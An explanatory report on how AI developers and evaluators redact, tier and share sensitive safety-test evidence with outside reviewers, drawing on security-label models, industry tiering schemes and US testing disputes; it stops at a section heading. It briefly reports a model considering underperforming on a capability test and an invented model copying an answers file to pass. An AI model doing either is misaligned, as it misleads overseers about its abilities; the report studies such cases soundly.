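# Redacting and Tiering Sensitive AI Safety Evidence for Outside Reviewers

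## What evidence leaves a secure setting, and why parts of it are withheld

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. These tests produce extensive records, as do the systems' later use and failures. Governments, research institutes and independent evaluators want to read these records because they have little reason to trust a company's claim that its model is safe if nobody outside the company can check the evidence. But the records may contain dangerous instructions, passwords, trade secrets and the names of private people, so those who hold them rarely share them in full. They cut some parts, rewrite or summarise others, and limit who may read the rest.

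An *evidence record* is any log, transcript, test item, result or report offered to support a claim about an AI system. An *outside reviewer* is a person or body that assesses the record but does not work for its holder. A *security boundary* lies between the record and the reviewer, and separates the people or systems that may hold certain information from those that may not.

### What a record adds to a score

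Published test results are usually percentages. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such a percentage can be misleadingly high or low. They divide the information behind it into inputs (the task, the tools, the standing instructions), execution (each step the system took, often with its reasoning) and outputs (the final answer, with the scorer's rubric and decision).

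The test question is the simplest record. It shows a reviewer what skill the test requires and how hard the test is, neither of which is obvious from a title.

A *transcript* is the stored sequence of a model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the developer keeps it, its reasoning. It lets a reviewer see how the model reached an answer, or why it did not. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wynne and Ududec, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran an automated analysis of 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused roughly 30 per cent of its tasks. The scoring counted refusals as failures, so anyone who saw only the score could have mistaken unwillingness for inability. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating the model is the worse error. Transcripts can also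 reveal inflated scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ready-made agent in the official code of TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this in the logs after they had finished evaluating the agent.

The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming.

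Scorer notes record why an answer passed or failed. They matter because scorers make mistakes. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an over-strict margin for accepting answers led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Incident logs cover events that nobody planned as a test. A reviewer reads them to learn what the system did, when staff noticed and what finally stopped it. A risk report draws on all this material and contains the developer's argument from the results to a conclusion, so a reviewer can ask which results the conclusion depends on most and which ones the developer explained away.

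There is limited evidence that a good summary of the transcript might not be an adequate substitute. Mohl and colleagues describe BenchGuard, an automated tool for finding faults in tests. On one scientific benchmark, adding full transcripts raised the share of faults that one model caught from 83.3 to 91.7 per cent. On a second benchmark, only summaries of the transcripts were available, and the gain was inconsistent. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the use of summaries may not explain the weaker result.

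### One invented record, from test to report

Suppose Company A tests its model M with 40 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. In question 17, a technician grows Organism X in Medium Y, the culture dies after Step 3, and M must explain why. M can search a folder of files. It opens one named "Organism X, answers", writes in its chain of thought that the file gives the cause, and replies "Cause Z". A second model scores the reply as correct and adds a note quoting the answer key, which matches the reply word for word.

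A staff member then labels each passage of the record. They label Organism X, Medium Y, Step 3 and Cause Z as *hazardous content*, meaning information that could help a reader cause serious harm. They label the address of the server that ran the test as security information, a line about how Company A trained M as commercial, and the name of the biologist who wrote the question as personal.

*Sanitisation*, which comes next, is any change that lowers a record's sensitivity, including rewording, summarising and merging many results into one figure. It also includes *redaction*, which means removing or covering chosen parts and leaving the rest readable. Company A's editor covers the labelled words. She also deletes the whole line about the file, because the file's name contains the organism's name, and the scorer's note, because it quotes the key.

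A colleague checks the result before it crosses the security boundary. He looks for anything dangerous that the editor missed, and he considers *leakage*, which is how much the released record improves a reader's guess about what she removed. If she had redacted Organism X but left Medium Y, and only three organisms grow in Medium Y, a reader could have narrowed hundreds of candidates to three. He finds neither problem and approves the release.

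The outside reviewer works at a university and holds a *clearance*, a formal decision that she may read information up to a stated level. To read this record, she must also have a *need to know*, meaning that her task requires this particular information. The version she receives contains a question with gaps in it and a mark for a correct answer, and she sees no reason to doubt the score. The public report then states that M answered 32 of the 40 questions correctly, against an average of 30 for human experts.

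Suppose that M had opened the answers file on 12 of the questions and got all 12 right. Without those questions, M has 20 correct answers out of 28, or 71 per cent, against the experts' 75. A gap that small on 28 questions is weak evidence that the experts are better, but the result no longer supports the claim that M outperforms them. Nobody in the chain lied. The colleague checked for danger and leakage but not for *materiality*, which is whether the removed content would change a reader's view of the conclusion it supports. If the editor had replaced the file's name with "file containing the answer", the organism would have stayed secret and the reviewer would have caught the fault.

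### Four reasons for withholding

The labels in the example stand for four different worries, and a leak costs something different under each.

**Misuse by readers** is the gravest risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which supplied much of the vocabulary here, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates a *data hazard*, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an *idea hazard*, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the facts are already public, because pointing out good options saves an adversary from having to find them among countless others. So it isn't enough for an editor to check whether a fact is already on the internet. Bostrom notes that concealment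 also carries risk, because an adversary who discovers it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

This worry differs from the others because a leak cannot be undone. Readers copy a text and pass it on, and a later correction cannot erase what people have learned. The leak harms strangers who had no say in the release.

**Security of the developer's systems** covers server details, the settings of monitoring software and known ways past a model's safeguards. A leak may do great damage, but the developer can usually repair the weakness. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, therefore allows wider sharing of a specific vulnerability once the developer has patched it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as an industry body. A method for making a pathogen more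 dangerous cannot be patched, so there is no such time limit on withholding it. A single passage can raise both concerns, because a working way past a model's safeguards may let a reader extract hazardous content that appears nowhere in the record.

**Commercial secrets** include training methods, proprietary test sets and the techniques that get the best performance out of a model. A leak shifts an advantage from one firm to another, which Bostrom classes as an intellectual property hazard. The firm's loss can be large even when the public loses almost nothing. Outsiders have most reason to be suspicious of this category, since a firm can hide an embarrassing result by calling it "commercially sensitive". Bostrom cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, lets developers see its reports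 before publication and point out confidential business information for redaction, but does not let them remove results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings.

**Personal data** in records includes the names of staff and test participants, and real users' conversations. A leak harms the individual. The harm can be slight or ruinous, and money does not always repair it, because a medical history, unlike a password, cannot be changed after it leaks. Reviewers seldom need names, so removing them usually removes little evidence. But they may well need to know about a person's expertise, such as that a trained virologist wrote the answer key.

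One common reason for withholding evidence fits none of the four. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them, which would make their scores meaningless. This problem, called *contamination*, harms the measurement rather than any person or firm. In its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, lists contamination alongside hazardous datasets and adversarial findings as grounds for withholding material. The network still starts from maximum transparency. It asks evaluators who cannot release a dataset to describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps to supply synthetic examples.

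### What readers lose when reports leave too much out

Developers tend to publish their test results in *model reports*, also called system cards, which accompany a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what such a report should contain when it covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and scoring of the test, the way testers drew out the model's abilities (*elicitation*), the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or none for each criterion. The points measure only disclosure, so a report on a badly designed test can score well if it shows readers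 how bad the test was.

STREAM lets developers leave dangerous details out of a report without penalty if they state that they gave the information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party attests to this in the report. One criterion calls for a sample question and answer, and the standard includes an example of how to redact them. The placeholders give the kind and rough length of the text they replace, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words, and a closing line gives the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Readers can therefore see how demanding the task is without learning how to perform it.

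*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tallies 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one or more reports, eight of them fully, and no report met the other seven. Counts for individual tests were lower than this combined tally. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, in part or in full, for any one test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and the o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 on one test to 11 of 20 on another.

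The worked cases are more informative than the counts. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on the harder form it recommends, where the model must identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. A reader of the report would not have seen this improvement. (SecureBio published its recommendation after the report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.) The Gemini report included no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them from other publications, the model outscored experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the humans had taken a harder version of one test. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in such general terms that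 a reader could not tell whether they tested recall or planning.

Very little of this missing material was dangerous. Human scores had already been published, and knowing a test's answer format would not help someone plan an attack. The comparison therefore measures thin reporting in general, rather than how much information is lost to redaction. All three reports omit sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest sensitivity as a possible motive for only the first two omissions. It is a weak excuse for omitting sample questions, because the Frontier Model Forum had recommended in March 2025, before any of the three reports appeared, that developers publish one redacted question per benchmark. None of the reports included one.

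The sample is small and was chosen to favour companies that were already comparatively open. Two analysts scored most tests independently, though only one made the first pass on Gemini, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. The models covered are now several generations old, and reports seem, according to the paper, to have grown more detailed over time.

### Two errors

Anyone preparing a record for release can disclose something harmful or remove something a reviewer needs to reach a correct judgment. Cutting more text makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Every method of redaction, tiering or supervised reading involves this tradeoff.

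How much a developer should disclose depends on what the test found. Some experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum, want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That claim rests entirely on the record of the model's failed attempt, which should contain less that a reader could misuse. If a model crosses the danger threshold, developers may reasonably publish the overall level of risk and keep most of the detail private. But once readers know that a developer withholds detail when the results are bad, they can take missing detail as a sign of a bad result.

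The errors also differ in who notices them. People may discover a harmful release through its consequences, and the holder will be blamed. Excessive removal is in principle easier to correct, since the holder can always release more, but the reviewer of question 17 had no reason to ask for a line she did not know existed. A cautious holder will therefore tend to remove too much. SecureBio tries to counter this by stating, whenever it redacts, whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR, another independent evaluator, has reviewed developers' own redactions with the same question in mind.

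## Levels of sensitivity and who is cleared to read them

The reviewer of question 17 held a clearance, yet Company A's editor redacted the record as if she had none. A holder with thousands of records and dozens of reviewers can't settle each case by instinct. It needs a label for every record, a label for every reader, and a rule for comparing them. Armies used such a rule for paper files long before computers, and computer scientists formalized it mathematically in the 1970s.

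### The formal model

Each reader and each record has a label, which consists of a level and a set of compartments. Levels are ranked, for example Public, Restricted and Secret. Compartments are subjects, such as biology or commercial information, and are not ranked. A label (L1, C1) *dominates* a label (L2, C2) if L1 is at least as high as L2 and C1 includes every compartment in C2. A reader may open a record only if the reader's label dominates the record's. A reader with the highest clearance but no biology compartment therefore can't open even a Restricted biology file. Compartments thus roughly limit access to people who need to know.

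Bell and LaPadula (1973) laid the foundations of the model in *Secure Computer Systems*, written at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The model treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next. A state consists of who has which files open, who has permission for what, and everybody's labels. If the first state is secure, and the machine refuses any request that would break a rule, every later state is secure too.

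The model has two main rules. *No reading up* is the condition just described. *No writing down* means that a person who has a record open may write only to files whose labels dominate the record's. Bell and LaPadula added the second rule after their first report, once they began to distinguish read access from write access. Without it, anyone with a secret file open could paste its contents into a public one, where everyone could read them without breaking the first rule. A separate table of individual permissions lets the holder refuse a person whose label would otherwise suffice.

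Suppose Company A labels the text of question 17 (Secret, {biology}). It labels the transcript (Secret, {biology, commercial}), because one line describes how the company trained the model. A reviewer with clearance (Secret, {biology}) can read the question, since her level is high enough and she holds the only compartment it needs. She can't read the transcript because she lacks the commercial compartment, even though she is cleared for the biology, which is the dangerous part. If Company A moved the training line to a separate file, she could read the rest of the transcript. So the way a holder divides its records into files partly determines who can read them.

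Suppose the editor, with the transcript open, tries to write "M answered 32 of the 40 questions correctly" in the public report. The second rule forbids this even though the sentence is harmless, because the rule depends only on the labels, not the content. If Company A always followed the rule, no result of a secret test could reach the public. Designers therefore exempt certain people or programs, known as *trusted subjects*, after checking that they will pass down only what is fit to release. The editor needs this exemption to sanitise documents. The model's guarantee covers only those who aren't exempt, so the holder has to rely on the editor's judgment and on whoever checks it.

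McLean (1987) showed why such exceptions matter with a hypothetical system he called Z. It responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting the request. Every state of system Z obeys both rules, yet any user can read any record. Some defenders of the model replied that it tacitly forbids changing the label of a record in use. McLean answered that Bell and LaPadula never stated this, that one of their own rules for a working computer violates it, and that a model without such changes would be too restrictive. Labels sometimes have to be lowered, but the two rules don't specify who may lower them or what checks must come first.

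### Classification in the United States

The US government ranks national security information by the harm that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. *Confidential* means damage to national security, *Secret* means serious damage, and *Top Secret* means exceptionally grave damage. An official with the authority to classify must decide that a document belongs at one of these levels. Compartments and need-to-know rules further limit who can read it.

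Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its category of *Restricted Data* covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Information on these subjects is restricted from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government has claimed that this applies even to information private citizens work out from public sources, but the courts have never settled the point. If a model produced a correct, unpublished weapons detail in a company's test, the transcript might contain Restricted Data that nobody at the company had clearance to read.

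Biology has no equivalent law. Much of the relevant knowledge comes from universities whose staff hold no clearance and expect to publish. Companies that test AI for biological risks have therefore had to devise their own labels.

### Schemes made for AI evidence

The Frontier Model Forum brief sorts 18 kinds of information from biological evaluations into three tiers. Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, the broad method, the expertise of any human participants, the headline results and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", meaning government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. They may also see fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and how testers enhanced the model's performance. Tier 3 is for those who must act on the information, such as the developer,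 the evaluator and sometimes a national security agency. It covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets.

The same test question can appear in more than one tier. The redacted example that the Forum wants in each public benchmark report belongs in Tier 1, and a version with the hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, belongs in Tier 2 or 3. For example, the public could see Question 17 with Organism X and Medium Y removed, while a trusted virologist could read the full question.

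The Forum's rule that disclosure may depend on the test's result applies to eight of the 18 kinds of information. The name of the tested model is normally public, for instance, but the Forum would withhold it if the test had exposed a flaw that significantly raised biological risk. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a developer can't settle all its labels before testing, and a developer that dislikes a result can choose the tier afterwards. Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put this information in Tier 2. The brief suggests that developers might still publish the hours they spent on the enhancement or the general principles they followed.

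In February 2026, the evaluator METR described the scheme it uses for its own staff. It assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and prefixes documents and chat channels with their level so that nobody has to remember it. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. These project silos are compartments in Bell and LaPadula's sense, since an equally senior colleague on another project can't see the material in them.

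METR pays unusual attention to how staff might let secrets slip. Its policy warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, thin walls, and betting in public prediction markets using inside knowledge. It also tells them not to confirm that they lack access to something. If a journalist asks whether METR is testing models from Companies A, B and C in turn, and hears "no", "no" and "I can't comment", the journalist learns that METR is testing Company C's model. New staff go through background and reference checks, then one-to-one training with mock questioning. METR also logs slips and near misses but doesn't publish the number.

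Outside evaluators face the opposite problem of getting enough access to do their work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. The levels are based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and each is matched to one of the code's standards.

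| Access level | Access to the model | Records of the company's own tests | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, chain of thought, versions without safety training | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output | Adds a detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
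| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal calculations | Adds full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

An evaluator at AL1 or AL2 can run its own tests but has to take the company's account of its internal tests largely on trust. The flaw in question 17 was visible only in the transcript, so an evaluator would have needed AL3 to find it in Company A's records. Charnock and colleagues say that companies could reach AL2 today. They describe AL3 as experimental, partly because outside evaluators had not yet tried such deep model access on closed models. But the scheme bundles transcripts with model internals at AL3, although sending someone a transcript is technically much simpler than opening up a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a company could offer AL1 access to the model and AL3 access to its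 records. They also concede that the code is open to interpretation and that their picture of current practice comes from public information. Practice could fall well short even of AL1. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A scheme from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, rates types of access by what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which drew on 39 experts and three online workshops and had support from Google. Their access-risk matrix sets types of access, such as querying a model or changing its internals, against dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Each cell is rated high, medium or low, or left unrated where the danger does not apply. A high rating means the attack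 or compromise would be significantly harder without that access.

Experts rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. They rated evaluation data and results among the least risky overall, with a medium risk of helping someone rebuild a model's capabilities or get past its safeguards, a low risk of weaponisation, and a high risk only of accidental exposure. Background checks look for people who might betray a secret, but an honest person can still send a file to the wrong address, so METR's prefixes and near-miss log may protect evaluation records more than stricter vetting would. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative rather than conclusive, and few incidents from actual third-party evaluations were available to test them against.

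Hurel and colleagues use the same labels, AL1 to AL3, but place the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. An evaluator and a developer could therefore agree on "AL1 access" with different understandings of whether it covers the chain of thought. RUSI's report calls for common tiers, which would fix this but wouldn't create common vetting. The Forum lists kinds of trusted organisation without saying how one joins the list, so a biologist whom one company trusts may have to be vetted again by the next.

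### Three attempts to share dangerous findings

Biologists and nuclear officials have already tried to give different readers different versions of the same dangerous material. The best-known attempt, which failed, involved research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Health officials and researchers with a legitimate need were to receive the full text separately.

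Nobody had a system for sending the full text only to qualified influenza laboratories. Someone would have had to choose the laboratories, check their staff and stop the text from spreading, across national borders and under export laws written for other purposes. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up such a system quickly. In March, the US board reviewed revised manuscripts and backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that spring and summer. The lack of a system wasn't the only reason for full publication, since the researchers had also clarified how dangerous the viruses were and what the work was good for. But without one, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing too little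 to be useful.

When Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* in October 2025, they had already arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, to control the sensitive data and code. The paper describes their study of the software that DNA suppliers use to spot orders for dangerous genes. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many of them. They warned the tools' makers in confidence, and after upgrades the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work.

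IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants give their name, affiliation and purpose, and experts review the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that can require secrecy. This vetting is much less thorough than a government clearance because the experts can't investigate an applicant's life, but scientists can apply on the same terms whether they work in Nairobi, São Paulo or Boston. An endowment pays for the service. The terms also provide for moving material to a lower tier when it becomes less dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

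In the third case, the government held the secret and the company needed its help. Anthropic wanted a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations, to tell dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from innocent ones about power stations, medicine or arms control. Its staff could not lawfully see the information that marks the difference, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, could. After testing Anthropic's models in a secure setting, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators at a level of sensitivity that the company's engineers were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to write hundreds of artificial conversations and trained the classifier on conversations of this kind. Using artificial conversations also meant that the company didn't have to give real users' conversations to the government.

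Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations in a preliminary test, with no false alarms. The NNSA acted as a trusted subject, writing down to a lower level what it had learned at a higher one. The engineers got a classifier that worked without learning any weapons secrets, but they can't check the NNSA's list of indicators. If the NNSA left out an indicator because it was too sensitive to share, the classifier may miss that kind of question. Test conversations written from the same list would probably not expose the gap, and only someone cleared to see both levels could tell that the indicator was missing.

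### Few readers and too many secrets

A holder has good reason to limit the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a record and a 20 per cent chance of spotting a given flaw in the evidence. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 10 readers (1 − 0.99^10) and 63 per cent with 100. The chance that at least one reader spots the flaw is 67 per cent with 5 readers, 89 per cent with 10, and 99 per cent with 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first few reviewers bring most of the benefit, while the risk of a leak keeps growing with each reviewer added.

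The calculation assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but cleared readers may make the same ones. Many of them trained in the same institutions and work for the same few agencies, so 10 of them may overlook what one outsider would have seen. The pool is also small. A reviewer of question 17 needs to know microbiology, understand how AI tests go wrong, hold the right clearance and have no stake in the result. US clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, which excludes a large share of the world's virologists. If the United States had classified the H5N1 work, Fouchier, who is Dutch, would ordinarily have been ineligible for a clearance to read his own paper.

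The government's own testers are also few. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department centre that assesses new AI models has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Holders also tend to label too much material, and to label it too high, partly because labels can rise automatically. Under an early rule for secure computers, any file that a user opened took on the highest level that the user had open at the time. If someone opened a dictionary while writing a top-secret briefing, the dictionary became top secret. Evaluation logs can end up with too high a label in the same way. One paragraph from a classified threat assessment, pasted into a 300-page log, may put the whole log out of a reviewer's reach, including the parts that would have revealed flaws in the test. Thomas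 Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, and read a great deal of classified material, said that three-quarters of what he read should not have been classified. This was his impression rather than a measured figure.

Officials who over-classify can fairly argue that a leak can't be undone and that harmless items can add up to a dangerous whole, as a later section explains. This argument is strongest for methods that stay dangerous for decades and weakest for facts whose value to the public expires quickly. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, raised the problem of expiring value when it sued the US government over its rules for testing AI models. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) measures the value of the records at issue in "weeks", because Congress was about to vote on related legislation and new models were already going through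 the process.

### Secret tests and public trust

The testing began with a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not describe this framework as classified.

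The administration finished the framework by early August, showed a draft to several large companies, and said it would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page because it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. One record was the seven-page framework. Another 28 consisted almost entirely of emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration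 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

Critics say that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that governments test models to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody knows the criteria or the evaluators, whether a model passes may depend on political favour as easily as on safety. Secrecy can also give large companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

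A Semafor columnist makes a case for keeping the tests secret, though he grants that secret tests inspire little confidence and that nobody runs secret safety tests on cars. He doubts that anyone can yet certify an AI model as safe, so he sees no meaningful seal of approval to hide. He thinks the real use of the process is to give the government early warning of what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. In its reply to Protect Democracy, the government says it is withholding the partner emails because the names come from confidential customer lists.

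The two sides disagree less about the test items than about the surrounding material. Homeland Security News Wire accepts that the government should classify details that could help an attacker, but objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. The government could answer that publishing exact criteria would let a developer tune a model to land just below the threshold. That would justify keeping the threshold secret, but hardly the legal basis for the programme or the terms on which companies take part. Outsiders can't say how much of the seven pages is sensitive without seeing them. Still, the claim that no part could be released is a strong one for a document that sets out a voluntary arrangement with private companies.

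Another US government body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has split a sensitive test report into public and private parts. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the safeguards of four well-known AI platforms in 2026 and published a report in November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the report names the platforms but does not identify them individually in the detailed findings, and it withholds the investigators' prompts and methods. The companies' objections are public, as is the auditors' concession that they ran too few trials to compare the platforms. The Commerce Department's centre, by contrast, has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

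## Ways to remove, replace and summarise sensitive content

On question 17, Company A's editor cut the line about the answers file because of one word in it, and never had to consider what else readers could learn from it. Editors are less likely to make this mistake if they start from what readers may and may not learn rather than from a list of words.

### From written policy to release

The holder first writes a policy in plain language. For question 17, it might be: "No reader may learn which organism died in Medium Y, or why. Every reader must be able to see what kinds of file M opened before it answered." The second sentence would have kept the evidence of the fault in the record.

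An editor or a program then finds and changes every passage that bears on the policy, including those that only hint at the secret. Next, the holder gives the new version to a person or language model that has never seen the original and asks what they can work out from it. Finally, someone who knows the subject compares the two versions and either approves the new one for release or sends it back.

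Records often need several rounds of redaction. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that removing text changes the context of what remains, and so can change how sensitive it is. For example, if readers know which ten organisms a test covers and the editor redacts only one name, they can work out which one is missing.

### Seven versions of one transcript

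An editor can change a passage in several ways, and each destroys different evidence. Here is a slightly fuller version of the transcript for question 17:

> M searched the folder for Organism X and opened the file "Organism X, answers". It reasoned: "In Medium Y I would expect Cause W, but the file says Cause Z, so I'll use that." It replied: "Cause Z".

| Method | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
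| Deletion | M searched the folder. It replied. |
| Typed placeholder | M searched the folder for ORGANISM-1 and opened the file "ORGANISM-1, answers". It reasoned: "In MEDIUM-1 I would expect CAUSE-1, but the file says CAUSE-2, so I'll use that." It replied: "CAUSE-2". |
| Generalisation | M searched the folder for a bacterium and opened the file "bacterium, answers". It reasoned: "In this broth I would expect a handling error, but the file says a chemical fault, so I'll use that." It replied: "A chemical fault". |
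| Paraphrase | M looked up the organism, found a file that gave the answer, and preferred it to its own explanation. |
| Summary | M consulted the folder and answered correctly. |
| Sampling | The full transcripts of 5 of the 40 questions, drawn at random. |
| Aggregate count | M opened a file of answers on 12 of the 40 questions and got all 12 right. |

Deletion protects the secret well, but the reviewer can confirm only that M searched and replied. Nothing marks the deletion, so she doesn't know there is a file to ask about.

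The typed placeholders preserve far more. Each one shows the kind of thing it replaces, and the same number always stands for the same term, so the reviewer can see that M's reply matches the file and differs from M's own explanation. Since the scorer marked CAUSE-2 correct, she can also infer that M would probably have failed without the file. She couldn't infer this if the editor had written CAUSE for both causes. She still can't judge how hard the question is or whether the answer key is right. An attacker can also learn from the placeholders how many items the editor hid and of what kind. The next section deals with such traces and with text that survives under a redaction mark.

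Generalisation replaces a term with a broader one, which keeps some of the scientific content. A microbiologist could still tell that the question concerns ordinary troubleshooting, but she could no longer be sure that M copied the file, because two different chemical faults would have the same description. The broader term must also cover enough candidates that a reader can't guess the original.

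A paraphrase is easy to read and keeps the main event, but the reviewer has to rely on the editor's interpretation. "Preferred" suggests a considered choice, whereas M wrote only "I'll use that". Someone studying whether M understood that it was cheating would need the original words. (A later section takes up paraphrased reasoning in the investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.)

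The summary in the table is true, but it completely hides the fault. A reviewer can compare it only with the score. Summaries contain what their writers thought important, so they won't include a problem that Company A's staff overlooked.

Sampling reduces the number of sensitive records the holder releases, but each record is as sensitive as before, so it suits a reviewer cleared to see them. She can check everything in the transcripts she receives. If M opened the answers file on 12 of the 40 questions, a random sample of 5 transcripts would miss all 12 about 15 per cent of the time, and a sample of 10 would miss them less than 2 per cent of the time. Sampling is less reliable for rare events. If M had opened the file only once, a sample of 5 would include that transcript only one time in eight. The reviewer should draw the sample herself, because a holder who draws it can leave out embarrassing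 transcripts.

The aggregate count reveals no biology and lets the reviewer recalculate M's score without the 12 questions. But someone first had to think of counting opened files, and the reviewer can't verify the count without the transcripts.

Company A could combine these methods by releasing all 40 transcripts with numbered placeholders and letting one cleared reviewer compare a random few with the originals. She would then be checking the editor's redactions as well as the model's behaviour.

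### Finding the passages

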